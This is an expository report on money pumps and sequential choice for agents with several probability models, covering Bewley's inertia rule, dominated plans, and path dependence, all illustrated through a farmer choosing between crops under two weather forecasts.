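# Money pumps and sequential choice for agents that act only when every model agrees

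## Agents with several models, and the ways they can choose in sequence

The standard account of rational choice in decision theory gives an agent one probability distribution over the ways the world might turn out and one utility function, which measures how much the agent values each outcome. The agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Given any two options, such an agent either prefers one or values them equally.

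Many agents have no single probability distribution. A central bank may have several forecasting models that fit the past about equally well, and a government may hear from experts who disagree. One cautious policy is to change course only when the change looks better under every model. An agent with this policy has no preference where its models conflict. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a series of offers can lead such an agent to a certain loss, or to pass up something that would be a gain under every model.

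Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planner that uses an ensemble of learned world models. On a simulated walking robot whose run ends once it becomes unstable, plans that looked good to only one member of the ensemble tended to fail, and combining the predictions pessimistically worked much better. Requiring agreement also makes agents act less often. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), language-model agents that answered only when three runs agreed reached 87 to 88 per cent accuracy for three of the four models tested, 6 to 14 points above a single run, but they answered only 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. Abstaining is a bigger problem for an agent that acts over many steps, because doing nothing is also a course of action and affects which options come later,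 whereas skipping a quiz question rules nothing out.

### Preference by unanimity

Call each probability distribution that the agent treats as plausible a model, and let P be the set of them. The agent unanimously prefers X to Y if and only if

E_p[u(X)] > E_p[u(Y)] for every p in P,

where u is the utility function and E_p the expected value under model p. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, use this definition. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, start from the weak version, "at least as good under every model", with ≥ in place of >. The difference matters only when two options tie under some model. If P contains a single model, both versions reduce to ordinary expected utility.

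The rest of this report uses the example of a farmer who has a field and two weather forecasts. The first forecast puts the chance of a wet season at 80 per cent and the second at 20 per cent, and she has no reason to trust one over the other. She can let the field for a fixed rent (S), plant a crop that thrives in the wet (A), or plant one that thrives in the dry (B). A-plus is A with a subsidy of 1, paid whatever the weather, and A-minus is A with a fee of 1.

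| Option | Utility if wet | Utility if dry | Expected value, model 1 (80% wet) | Expected value, model 2 (20% wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| A-minus | 11 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| A-plus | 13 | 3 | 11 | 5 |

Only the last two columns matter, and the shorthand A = (10, 4) gives them in order. Every crop beats the rent under both models, so the farmer unanimously prefers each of them to S. She also prefers A-plus to A, and A to A-minus. She has no preference between A and B, since A is ahead by 6 under the first model and behind by 6 under the second. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, which means they leave a pair of options unranked without treating the two as equally good.

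The two forecasts, 20 and 80 per cent, represent the whole range between them. If the chance of a wet season is q, A is worth 2 + 10q and B is worth 12 − 10q. Both values are linear in q, so an option that is better at 20 and 80 per cent is better at every chance in between, and adding the intermediate forecasts would not change any ranking. Kurata and Nakamura use the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, for a politician who compares a status quo worth 0 with a reform worth 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other. The reform's expected value is −50 at one end of the range and 10 at the other, and it breaks even at a probability of 0.7, so she cannot rank it against the status quo.

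Models can also differ in their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes agents whose incomplete preferences correspond to a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. Two advisers might share a forecast but differ on how much a harvest matters compared with resting the soil. The same test applies, with each pair counting as one model.

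Unanimity is about expected outcomes, so an option that every model prefers can turn out worse than the alternative. If the rent were 3, the farmer would still prefer A under both forecasts, but in a dry year she would get 2 when she could have had 3.

### Gaps and ties

The agent has a preferential gap between A and B, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An agent is indifferent between two options when it regards each as at least as good as the other, which for the farmer means that the options have equal expected value under every model. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), says that an indifferent person lacks a preference because they have judged the options to be equally good, whereas an undecided person has reached no such judgement.

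The usual test for distinguishing indifference from a gap is to improve one option slightly. A sweetening of an option is a version that is certainly a little better in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and a souring is a version that is certainly a little worse. If the agent is indifferent between two options, sweetening or souring one of them creates a preference. For example, if a second seed merchant sells the wet-season crop on identical terms, the farmer is indifferent between the merchants, and a subsidy of 1 from either is enough to make her prefer that merchant. If there is a gap between the options, they can remain unranked after the change. A-plus = (11, 5) is better than A and A-minus = (9, 3) is worse, but both are still unranked against B = (4, 10).

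The table shows how large a change to A is needed before both models rank the pair the same way. A sweetening must add more than 6 to A's value to put A ahead of B under the second model as well, and a souring must subtract more than 6 to put B ahead under the first. Any smaller change leaves the pair unranked.

Two options can both be unranked against a third and still be ranked against each other. A-plus and A are both unranked against B, for example, yet the farmer prefers A-plus to A. Unanimous preference, however, is transitive: if X beats Y and Y beats Z under every model, then X beats Z under every model. The farmer's preferences therefore never form a cycle, even though they can leave some pairs unranked.

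Some economists have doubted that the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap matters in practice, since an agent that has to choose will choose something, and an observer can infer a preference from the choice. One answer is the sweetening test, because the two attitudes lead to different patterns of choice. The discussion beneath the online post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains another. An agent with a preferential gap that picks B from a menu of A, A-plus and B has not shown that it prefers B to A-plus, because it may well pick A-plus from the same menu next time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a machine that makes this mistaken inference. People who rate pairs of chatbot answers usually have to pick one, and a person who cannot compare them may pick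 differently on different days. Her choices then look irrational if the system assumes that her preferences are complete.

Under the inertia rule in Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), an agent that faces a gap keeps the status quo, leaving it only for an alternative that it unanimously prefers. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) points out that the rule does not settle which alternative to take when several beat the status quo. For example, a farmer who starts with S may move to either A or B if both beat S. The other common reading of a gap lets the agent pick either option.

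### Trees, plans and dominated plans

A decision tree shows a series of choices in order. Squares mark choice points, circles mark chance events, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan, which some authors call a strategy or a policy, specifies what the agent will choose at every choice point it may reach while following the plan. Each model assigns its own probabilities to the branches at a chance event, so a plan has an expected value under each model, just as a single option does.

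Suppose the farmer has already agreed to grow the wet-season crop, and a dealer announces two offers in advance. The first is to swap A for B. If she refuses, she keeps A and the dealing stops. If she accepts, the dealer will offer to take B back and return the wet-season crop, less a fee of 1, which is A-minus. The tree has two squares and three plans:

- refuse the first swap and keep A, worth (10, 4);
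- accept it and then keep B, worth (4, 10);
- accept both swaps and end with A-minus, worth (9, 3).

A plan is dominated if it is worse under every model than another available plan. Accepting both swaps is dominated by refusing the first. Neither of the other two plans is dominated, and the farmer's preferences do not rank them against each other.

The tree comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The difficulty arises at the second square, where the farmer has given up A and faces only B and A-minus, which are unranked. Many theorists accept decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. On that principle, A is irrelevant at the second square, and nothing in her preferences rules out paying the fee.

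### Four ways through the tree

Whether the farmer ends with A-minus depends on how she moves through the tree. Assume for now the permissive reading, on which she may pick either of two unranked options. (Under inertia, with A as her status quo, she would simply refuse the first swap.)

A myopic chooser judges each step as if it were her only choice. She finds A and B unranked, so she may swap A for B. She then finds B and A-minus unranked, so she may swap again. She can therefore end up with A, B or A-minus, even though A dominates A-minus.

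Under naive choice, the farmer compares all three plans in the tree, rules out the one that ends in A-minus because A beats it, and starts on either of the others. If she starts on the plan for B, she compares the plans again at the second square, where A is no longer available. No remaining option beats A-minus, so she may take it even though she ruled it out earlier. The error in naive choice is that she picks a plan without asking whether she will carry it out.

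A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, predicts what she would do at the last square, and treats the earlier choice as a choice between the predicted results. This method works when preferences are complete, but here her preferences don't determine whether she would keep B or take A-minus. If she knows from habit that she would keep B, the first choice is between A and B, and it seems she may choose either. If she doesn't know, swapping could bring her B, which she does not prefer to A, or A-minus, which she likes less than A. Gustafsson argues that she should keep A in both cases, because the first swap can lead to something worse than A and to nothing she prefers to it.

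The resolute farmer adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it. She plans either to keep A or to swap it for B and keep B. If she swaps, she later turns down A-minus because her plan excludes it, so she never ends with the dominated outcome. This requires her to let a past decision guide her choice at the second square, which separability forbids.

The standard illustration of this topic is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still sail home. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a naive Ulysses sails past unbound, meaning to go on, but stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast. The song will change what Ulysses wants. The farmer, by contrast, has the same forecasts and values at both squares, but her preferences don't settle the second choice.

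In other trees, a resolute agent may have to take an option she values less than another on offer. Kikuti and colleagues work through an example in which the agent has complete preferences but departs from expected utility because she weights outcomes by their rank. At the start she values the three available plans at about 1,125, 1,000 and 924. To carry out the best plan, she must choose, at a later square, an option she will then value at 2,494 over one she will value at 3,000. A resolute agent does this. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would not, and settles for the plan worth 1,000. A naive agent sets out on the best plan but switches at the later square, and so carries out the worst of the three. In the farmer's tree the resolute chooser does not have to act against her preferences in this way, because she does not prefer A-minus to B.

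The names vary. Kikuti and colleagues call the agent who switches "myopic", and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses "naive" and "myopic" for the same approach. Gustafsson distinguishes them, which is useful because only the naive chooser looks at the whole tree before she moves.

### Losing for certain and missing a certain gain

An agent can do badly in a sequence of choices in two ways. It suffers a sure loss if it ends with something worse, under every model, than what it started with and could have kept. The farmer suffers a sure loss if she starts with A = (10, 4) and ends with A-minus = (9, 3). An agent forgoes a sure gain if it ends with something worse, under every model, than another plan would have given it, even if it is better off than when it began. A farmer who starts with the rent, S = (2, 2), and ends with A-minus when she could have had A has followed a dominated plan, although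 she is better off than before under both forecasts.

An agent can forgo a sure gain by refusing every trade it is offered. The philosopher Adam Elga published an example in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it. Someone offers two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the agent's models cover every possible bias, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so the models disagree about whether accepting it is better than refusing, and the agent may refuse both. Together, the bets pay 5 whichever way the coin lands, so an agent that refuses both loses nothing but ends up with 5 less than if it had accepted both.

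If the agent could have refused every offer, a sure loss always involves a forgone gain too, because refusing would have been better under every model. But a forgone gain need not involve a sure loss, as the coin example shows. Writers do not always distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on decision theory uses "sure loss" for any plan that is surely worse, by the agent's own standards, than another she might have chosen, which covers both cases. Gustafsson's central principle is narrower, holding that an agent is irrational if it knowingly pays for what it would have kept by refusing every offer. He does not treat every missed improvement as proof of irrationality, because in some infinite series of trades even an agent with clearly rational preferences will miss one.

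### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A money pump is a sequence of offers, known to the agent in advance, that leads it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The classic example is an agent with cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has offered a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has the original offer again and has lost $60.

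A candidate who knew what was coming could foil this version by stopping partway, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight does not help. The dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers a swap to the associate post, and if that is refused too, a swap to the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step, the candidate would accept the assistant post, preferring it to the full professorship. The middle step is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate post. The first step is then a choice between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. The candidate prefers the latter and pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

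That pump is forcing, because the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. In a non-forcing pump, the preferences always allow the agent to go along, but at some step they also allow it to refuse.

Preferences by unanimity are never cyclic, so the dean's scheme does not work on the farmer. A pump against her has to exploit the gaps in her preferences, and the dealer's two swaps are the simplest attempt. The swaps are non-forcing, since she can refuse the first, or accept it and then keep B, without acting against any of her preferences. The dealer therefore cannot count on the fee, and may trade one crop for the other without earning anything. Gustafsson grants that this makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, and he then uses further assumptions about rational choice to build a forcing pump against incomplete preferences.

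## The case for staying put unless every model approves

Under Bewley's inertia rule, the farmer refuses the dealer's first swap and keeps A, so the dealer never gets to propose A-minus. The rule also protects her against any other sequence of offers, and this protection is the main argument for it.

### What Bewley removed and what he added

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs exist to make investments whose outcomes are uncertain. He separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley wanted to state this distinction rigorously, and started from a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In it, an agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a result, or a lottery with known odds, to every state of the world. The main axioms are completeness, transitivity and independence. Independence requires that mixing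 two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that satisfies these axioms and a few technical ones acts as if it maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution. Bewley removed completeness and kept the other axioms.

A set of distributions then replaces the single one, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first ranks higher under every distribution in the set. Rigotti and Shannon apply this representation to trading in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (2005) and note that the set has only one member if preferences are complete.

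The set of models comes from independence, which implies that only the state-by-state difference between two acts matters. Swapping S for A, for example, gives the farmer 10 more in a wet year and the same in a dry one. Independence and transitivity together imply that adding or mixing two favourable differences gives another favourable difference, so the favourable differences form a convex cone. If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space, and its flat boundary corresponds to one probability distribution. If preferences are incomplete, the cone is narrower and is the intersection of several half-spaces, each corresponding to one model.

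This representation also expresses Knight's distinction. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls an event risky if its probability is known and ambiguous otherwise. For the farmer, a fair coin toss is risky because both her models give heads a 50 per cent probability, while a wet season is ambiguous.

Nothing so far tells the agent what to do when its models disagree. If it may choose either way, its successive choices may be inconsistent. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* gives this as Bewley's reason for adding inertia. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, say inertia in markets is meant to rule out unmotivated bets, in which a trader ends up with something she cannot compare with what she had. Inertia is an assumption about behaviour that does not follow from the other axioms. The published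 version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), offers three ways to make it precise and defends it as rational.

How often the agent moves depends on how far its models differ. Suppose the rent were 5 instead of 2. The wet-season crop is worth more than 5 only if the chance of a wet season is above 30 per cent, so the farmer doesn't plant it, because her second forecast puts the chance at 20 per cent. If better data raised that forecast to 35 per cent, she would plant. She could also plant half the field with each crop, which gives her 7 whatever the weather if utility is proportional to the harvest. This is better than a rent of 5 under both forecasts, although neither crop alone is.

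### Why accepted trades cannot drain the agent

Let X₀ be what the agent holds at the start and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ what it holds after each trade it accepts, with any fees already taken off. Under inertia it accepts the k-th trade only if

E_p[u(Xₖ)] > E_p[u(Xₖ₋₁)] for every p in P.

Linking these inequalities for any one model gives

E_p[u(Xₙ)] > E_p[u(Xₙ₋₁)] > … > E_p[u(X₀)].

Since this holds for every p, an agent that accepts at least one trade ends up with something better, under every model, than what it started with. It can therefore never end up with its original holding minus a fee, which would be worse under every model.

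The proof does not require the agent to look ahead, so even a myopic agent is safe from a dealer who knows its models, tailors the offers to them and conceals what comes next.

The status quo must change with each trade. Suppose the farmer starts with the rent of 2 and keeps comparing every offer with it. She accepts A, then swaps A for B and B for A-minus, because each beats the rent. She has paid a fee to get back an inferior version of a crop she already held. If she instead compares each offer with what she currently holds, she stops at A.

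The farmer also compares the two options under one model at a time. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) studies a stricter standard, on which the new option's lowest expected value must exceed the status quo's highest. If she held A and applied this standard, she would turn down a free subsidy, because A-plus (A with the subsidy) is worth as little as 5 and A as much as 10. Under Bewley's rule she would accept it, because A-plus is worth 1 more than A under each forecast. The two standards agree when the value of the status quo is certain, as it is with the rent.

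The guarantee covers only how the agent's final holding compares with its first one, not with the others it could have had, so an inertial agent can still forgo a sure gain.

### Learning between trades

Agents usually learn something between one offer and the next. Suppose that before the k-th offer the agent observes a signal s, updates each model by Bayes' rule, and trades only if every updated model approves. Let Dₖ be the change in utility that this step brings, which is zero if the agent refuses. Then for every model p and every signal s to which p gave a positive probability,

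E_p[Dₖ | s] ≥ 0.

Before the signal arrives, the expected change under p is the average over the signals that might come, weighted by the probabilities that p gives them:

E_p[Dₖ] = Σₛ p(s) · E_p[Dₖ | s] ≥ 0.

Adding up the steps shows that, judged at the start, trading this way is worth at least as much as staying put under every model. It is worth strictly more under any model that assigns positive probability to a signal after which the agent trades.

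For example, suppose the farmer holds A and will receive a seasonal report that is right 90 per cent of the time in wet and dry seasons alike. A dealer will then offer to exchange A for B for a fee of 1. If the report predicts a dry season, the probability of a wet one falls from 80 to about 31 per cent under the first model and from 20 to about 3 per cent under the second. Both models then approve the exchange, with expected gains of about 2.8 and 8.5. If the report predicts a wet season, both models favour A and she refuses. The probability of a dry report is 26 per cent under the first model and 74 per cent under the second, so the expected gains before the report arrives are 0.74 and 6.26. Exchanging only after a dry report is therefore worth (10.74, 10.26), compared with (10, 4) for holding A regardless.

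The signal must include everything the agent learns, including anything it can infer from the offer itself. If the dealer has seen a better forecast and proposes the exchange only when it is bad for the farmer, her models must account for that. The agent must also keep consulting all its original models. If it drops one after a surprising observation, it may accept a trade that the dropped model would have vetoed, and the average gain under that model can be negative. Adding models does no harm, because it only makes approval harder to get.

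### Problems that run over many periods

An agent that faces a long series of decisions may want to plan ahead instead of waiting for offers. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, calls a plan for the whole period a program, and calls a program maximal if the agent prefers no other program to it. When the agent's preferences require every model to agree, the maximal programs are the ones that no other program dominates.

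Standard planners use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period, calculating the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it. Bewley develops an analogue called maxmin programming. He also shows that an agent may not need a detailed plan for every contingency to achieve maximality. In certain circumstances, a finite calculation in each period is enough, one that ignores distant future states and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. Bewley compares such an agent to a satisficer, Herbert Simon's term for someone who stops looking once they find an option that is good enough.

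Maximality is less demanding than optimality. If a plan has the highest expected utility under even one model, no other plan can beat it under every model, so it is maximal. The farmer's plans to plant A and to plant B are both maximal for this reason. Collecting the rent of 2 is not maximal, although an inertial farmer who never receives an offer will keep collecting it.

### One agent as a committee

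A rule that requires every model's approval works like a committee in which each member has a veto. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online post, uses these terms to restate its author's earlier argument, which it then questions. According to that argument, a market of traders who each maximise their own utility cannot be exploited, even though the market as a whole does not maximise any utility function. The trades the market will accept depend on those it has already made, so its implied preferences are incomplete. The argument then generalises to the claim that any system that has incomplete preferences and cannot be exploited can be treated as a market or committee of utility maximisers.

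When outcomes are certain and there are finitely many options, the committee is easy to find. One looks for a set of complete rankings that all put X above Y exactly when the agent prefers X to Y, and gives each ranking to one member. Two members are enough for the farmer's crops. The first ranks them A-plus, A, A-minus, B, and the second ranks them B, A-plus, A, A-minus. They agree that A-plus beats A and that A beats A-minus, but they disagree about every comparison with B. Their rankings match the orders of the crops under her two forecasts.

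When outcomes are uncertain, one can instead start with the preferences of a group's members. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a result by Danan and colleagues about groups whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. Under certain principles for combining the members' preferences, the group behaves like a single agent with Bewley's preferences and one shared utility function. Its set of models contains the members' beliefs and all weighted averages of them. A member with moderate beliefs therefore changes nothing, like the farmer's intermediate forecasts, while a member with an extreme forecast can block trades that everyone else wants.

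Bewley drew a similar consequence for business in *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, arguing that people are reluctant to take on new risks they cannot evaluate, and even more so when they must take them together. Innovation then falls mainly to individual investors who are unusually willing to face uncertainty.

### The charge of status quo bias

Psychologists have long treated a preference for the status quo as an error. In the endowment effect, for example, people ask much more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it. An inertial agent does the same. If a unit of utility is worth a dollar, the farmer will buy the wet-season crop only for less than $4, its value under her less favourable forecast. Once she has it, she will sell it only for more than $10.

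Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, replies that such behaviour is a consequence of rationality. People who cannot compare two options can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have until something unambiguously better comes along, so an observer should expect a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. Mandler adds that one set of incomplete judgements can explain all of a person's choices over time, whereas behavioural economists assume a new preference at each decision and so risk a theory that no evidence could refute. *Choices without preferences* similarly distinguishes evaluating options from acting on the evaluation. It argues that caution in acting explains the endowment effect better than loss aversion, which distorts the evaluation and is psychologists' usual explanation. The philosopher Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*,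 treats keeping the status quo as a reasonable rule of thumb for agents who regard some options as incommensurate in value.

The no-drain proof supports Mandler's claim about harm, but other rules also give some protection. The farmer could pick one forecast and always act on it. Each trade would then raise her expected utility under that forecast, so she could never end with something worse under both. But her expected utility under the other forecast could still fall sharply. If she adopts the first forecast and swaps B for A, her expected utility under the second falls from 10 to 4. Inertia prevents such a fall under any model, but it makes her final holding depend on what she held first and on the order in which offers arrive.

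### What staying put can cost

A group of cautious agents may trade very little. Suppose a neighbour has the same forecasts as the farmer and holds the dry-season crop while she holds the wet-season one. By pooling their harvests they could each have 7 whatever the weather. But the first forecast values the farmer's crop at 10 and the second values the neighbour's at 10, so each has a model on which the deal is a loss. Dana and Riedel analyse markets of this kind with risk-averse traders, who always insure fully against events with known probabilities. If ambiguity is low, there is an equilibrium in which they also insure against uncertain events, but above a critical level there are equilibria in which they do not insure against them at all. Neither the farmer nor her neighbour prefers a certain 7 to what they hold, so by their own standards they have not missed a gain. An outsider who knew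 the true chance of rain might well think that both should have insured.

Inertia can also leave policy advisers with few recommendations to make. Mandler notes in *Economics without Preferences* that when people lack precise valuations, many and sometimes all policies count as efficient, because almost any change makes someone worse off by one of their standards. Mandler therefore judges policies without referring to preferences, for instance by compensating people so that they can still make the trades they made before.

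Institutions often privilege the status quo. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, the economist Charles Manski warns that this can prevent a society from learning whether an innovation works. If the models disagree about a new policy, nobody tries it, so no evidence arrives that could settle the disagreement.

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, proposes choosing what share of the population should receive the innovation, rather than deciding yes or no for everyone. He chooses the share by minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a new seed will turn out to be worth either 10 or 2 for a whole field, and the rent is 5. Sowing none of the field risks a shortfall of 5, and sowing all of it risks a shortfall of 3. Sowing five eighths limits the shortfall to just under 2. Manski finds that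 when the best policy is ambiguous, the minimax-regret share is always fractional unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the value of diversification with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and giving a patient both is fatal. If everyone falls ill at once, a health agency can either give everyone the same treatment, in which case all live or all die, or give each treatment to half the population, which saves half. Manski thinks both choices are defensible. The case for splitting is stronger if infection comes in two waves, because the first patients' results show which treatment to give the rest.

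An inertial agent can sometimes approve such a trial. Suppose one of the farmer's models gives the new seed an 80 per cent chance of being the good kind, the other gives it 20 per cent, and sowing a tenth of the field for one season will show which kind it is. Under the less favourable model, the trial has an expected loss of 0.14 in the first season and an expected gain of 1 in each later season, since there is a one-in-five chance that she can replace a rent of 5 with a crop worth 10. Both models approve if she counts even one later season. If she considers only the coming harvest, the less favourable model vetoes the trial every year. A model that gave the seed no chance of being the good kind would veto it however far ahead she looked.

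## How the order of offers decides where the agent ends up

Inertia keeps the farmer from ending up worse off than she started, but it does not determine which of several improvements she ends up with. Suppose she starts with the rent, S = (2, 2), and gets three offers over the winter, each only once. The offers are the wet-season crop, A = (10, 4); the dry-season crop, B = (4, 10); and a rent of 5 from a new tenant, C = (5, 5). Each takes up the whole field, so she can have only one at a time.

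All three beat S under both forecasts, so she accepts whichever comes first. If she holds A, she refuses B and C because they are worth 4 and 5 under the first forecast, against 10 for A. If she holds B, she refuses A and C because they are worth less than B under the second forecast. If she holds C, she refuses A because it is worth only 4 under the second forecast, and B because it is worth only 4 under the first. Whoever sets the order of offers therefore decides which crop she ends up with, and a merchant selling wet-season seed can secure the sale by calling before the others.

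How much the order matters depends on how far the models differ. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2020) measures the incompleteness of an agent's beliefs about an event by the distance between the highest and lowest probability in its set, which for the farmer's wet season is 0.6. In the paper's model, an investor with more incomplete beliefs reacts less to price changes, and an observer can predict the investor's portfolio less precisely. The farmer's final choice is likewise easier to predict when her forecasts are closer together. If they were 40 and 60 per cent, each crop would be worth 6 or more under both, so she would give up C for either crop and could end only with A or B. With a single forecast, the order would matter only if two offers tied.

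### What the order cannot do

Whatever order the offers come in, the farmer never ends up with something that is worse under every model than an offer she refused. This holds for any set of models if she can have only one of the offers at a time, if she can take each offer whatever she has when it arrives, and if she accepts every offer that is better under every model than what she has.

To prove it, let Y be an offer she refused, Xⱼ₋₁ what she held when Y arrived, and Xₙ what she holds at the end. Suppose that Y beats Xₙ under every model. By the no-drain proof, any trades she accepted after refusing Y improved her holding under every model, so for every p in P

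E_p[u(Y)] > E_p[u(Xₙ)] ≥ E_p[u(Xⱼ₋₁)].

But then Y was already better than her holding under every model when it was offered, so she would have accepted it, contradicting the assumption that she refused it. Any offer she accepted and later traded away is also worse than Xₙ, so nothing she could have taken dominates what she ends with.

Someone who sets the order can therefore lead her to any undominated offer that beats her starting point by putting that offer first. They cannot lead her to any other offer. If the winter's offers also included A-minus = (9, 3), no order would leave her with it, because A would replace it. Repeating the same offers would not help her, since none of them beats what she already has.

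### Offers that depend on one another

The proof fails if the farmer can reach an option only through another one. Suppose a co-operative offers its members terms worth D = (12, 6), but admits only growers of the dry-season crop. If she holds A, she refuses B and never gets the co-operative's offer, although swapping A for B and then B for D would have been better under both forecasts. Accepting an offer can also rule out a better one. If D were open only to people with an unplanted field, she would lose the chance to take it by accepting A.

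*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates this distinction with pizzas. Anyone can accept an offer to exchange whatever they hold for a pepperoni pizza, but only someone with a mushroom pizza can accept an offer to exchange mushroom for anchovy. With offers of the second kind, an item can be valuable because of what it can be traded for. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is valuable even to someone who dislikes it, though less so as the time left for trading runs out. The agent would then have to look ahead and compare holdings by what they can lead to under each model.

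The proof also fails if offers can be combined, as the two bets on a coin of unknown bias can. Comparing the final holding with each bet separately does not show the gain the agent has passed up.

### A coin flip that beats C

Even when the proof applies, it compares the farmer's final holding only with the offers, not with lotteries over them. A fair coin flip between A and B is worth half of 10 plus half of 4 under each forecast, or (7, 7), which beats C = (5, 5). Any lottery that gives A with a probability between one sixth and five sixths, and B otherwise, also beats C under both forecasts.

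C is never the best offer, whatever the chance of a wet season. B is worth more than 7 if that chance is below 50 per cent, and A is worth more than 7 if it is above. An agent with a single forecast would therefore never choose C from the three, but the farmer ends with C in two of the six possible orders. If she knew that all three offers were coming and had a coin, she could refuse C, flip the coin to choose between A and B, and accept only that crop. This plan dominates accepting C.

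She must treat the result of the flip as binding. Suppose she holds C and agrees to exchange it for whichever crop the coin picks. If it picks A, then under her second forecast A is worth 4 and C is worth 5. If she then applied the inertia rule again, with C still as her status quo, she would back out.

### A moving or a fixed status quo

All of this assumes that the status quo moves with each trade. If the farmer keeps comparing offers with her original rent, (2, 2), a dealer can give her A = (10, 4), replace it with A-minus = (9, 3), and then replace that with a version worth (8, 2.5). All three beat the rent under both forecasts, but each replacement leaves her worse off under both than she was before it. For the last step, the dealer could charge about 1.17 more after a wet season and 0.33 more after a dry one, since another flat fee of 1 would bring her to (8, 2), which only ties with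 the rent under the second forecast. The dealer can continue until almost all of her gain over the rent is gone.

A fixed status quo doesn't remove the influence of order either. It gives the advantage to the last acceptable offer instead of the first:

| Order of offers | Result if the status quo moves | Result if it stays at S |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | C |
| A, C, B | A | B |
| B, A, C | B | C |
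| B, C, A | B | A |
| C, A, B | C | B |
| C, B, A | C | A |

The farmer still never falls below the rent, but she can end up with something worse under both forecasts than an option she traded away earlier.

### Is path dependence irrational?

An economist who infers preferences from choices will find the inertial farmer inconsistent. The farmer keeps B when offered A-plus and keeps A when offered B, but gives up A for A-plus. If keeping an option shows that it is at least as good as the alternative, then A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A-plus, and A-plus is better than A. Mandler accepts that choices made over time can be intransitive in this way, but argues that they do no harm under inertia.

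Behavioural economists usually explain such choices by assuming that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several people, so nobody can say whether a trade made that person better off. If her preferences are fixed but incomplete, some trades can be judged. By the farmer's own standards, moving from A to A-minus is a loss, while moving from A to B is neither a gain nor a loss. Mandler therefore sees no reason to expect people to grow out of keeping the status quo.

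The undominated-endpoint proof supports this view for exclusive offers, but the coin flip shows that an agent can satisfy it and still do worse than it could have.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, describe an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989. When participants chose between two goods, almost half took the first. When participants started with the first good and could exchange it for the second, about 90 per cent kept it. This pattern would be expected if many participants could not rank the goods, though other researchers have questioned how to interpret such experiments.

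Masatlioglu and Ok's general model rules out cycles, in which an agent moves from x to y, from y to z and from z back to x. But it allows an agent that holds z to refuse y, accept x, and then want to exchange x for y. If y is no longer on offer by then, the agent is stuck with x. A stricter version prevents this by requiring acceptable moves to be transitive, so an agent willing to move from z to x and from x to y is also willing to move directly from z to y. Unanimous preference is transitive, and the undominated-endpoint proof relies on this.

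The stricter version includes an axiom from *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005). If an agent picks an option from a menu while holding something else, it must pick only that option from the same menu once it holds that option. The axiom therefore assumes the farmer's attachment to whatever she took first.

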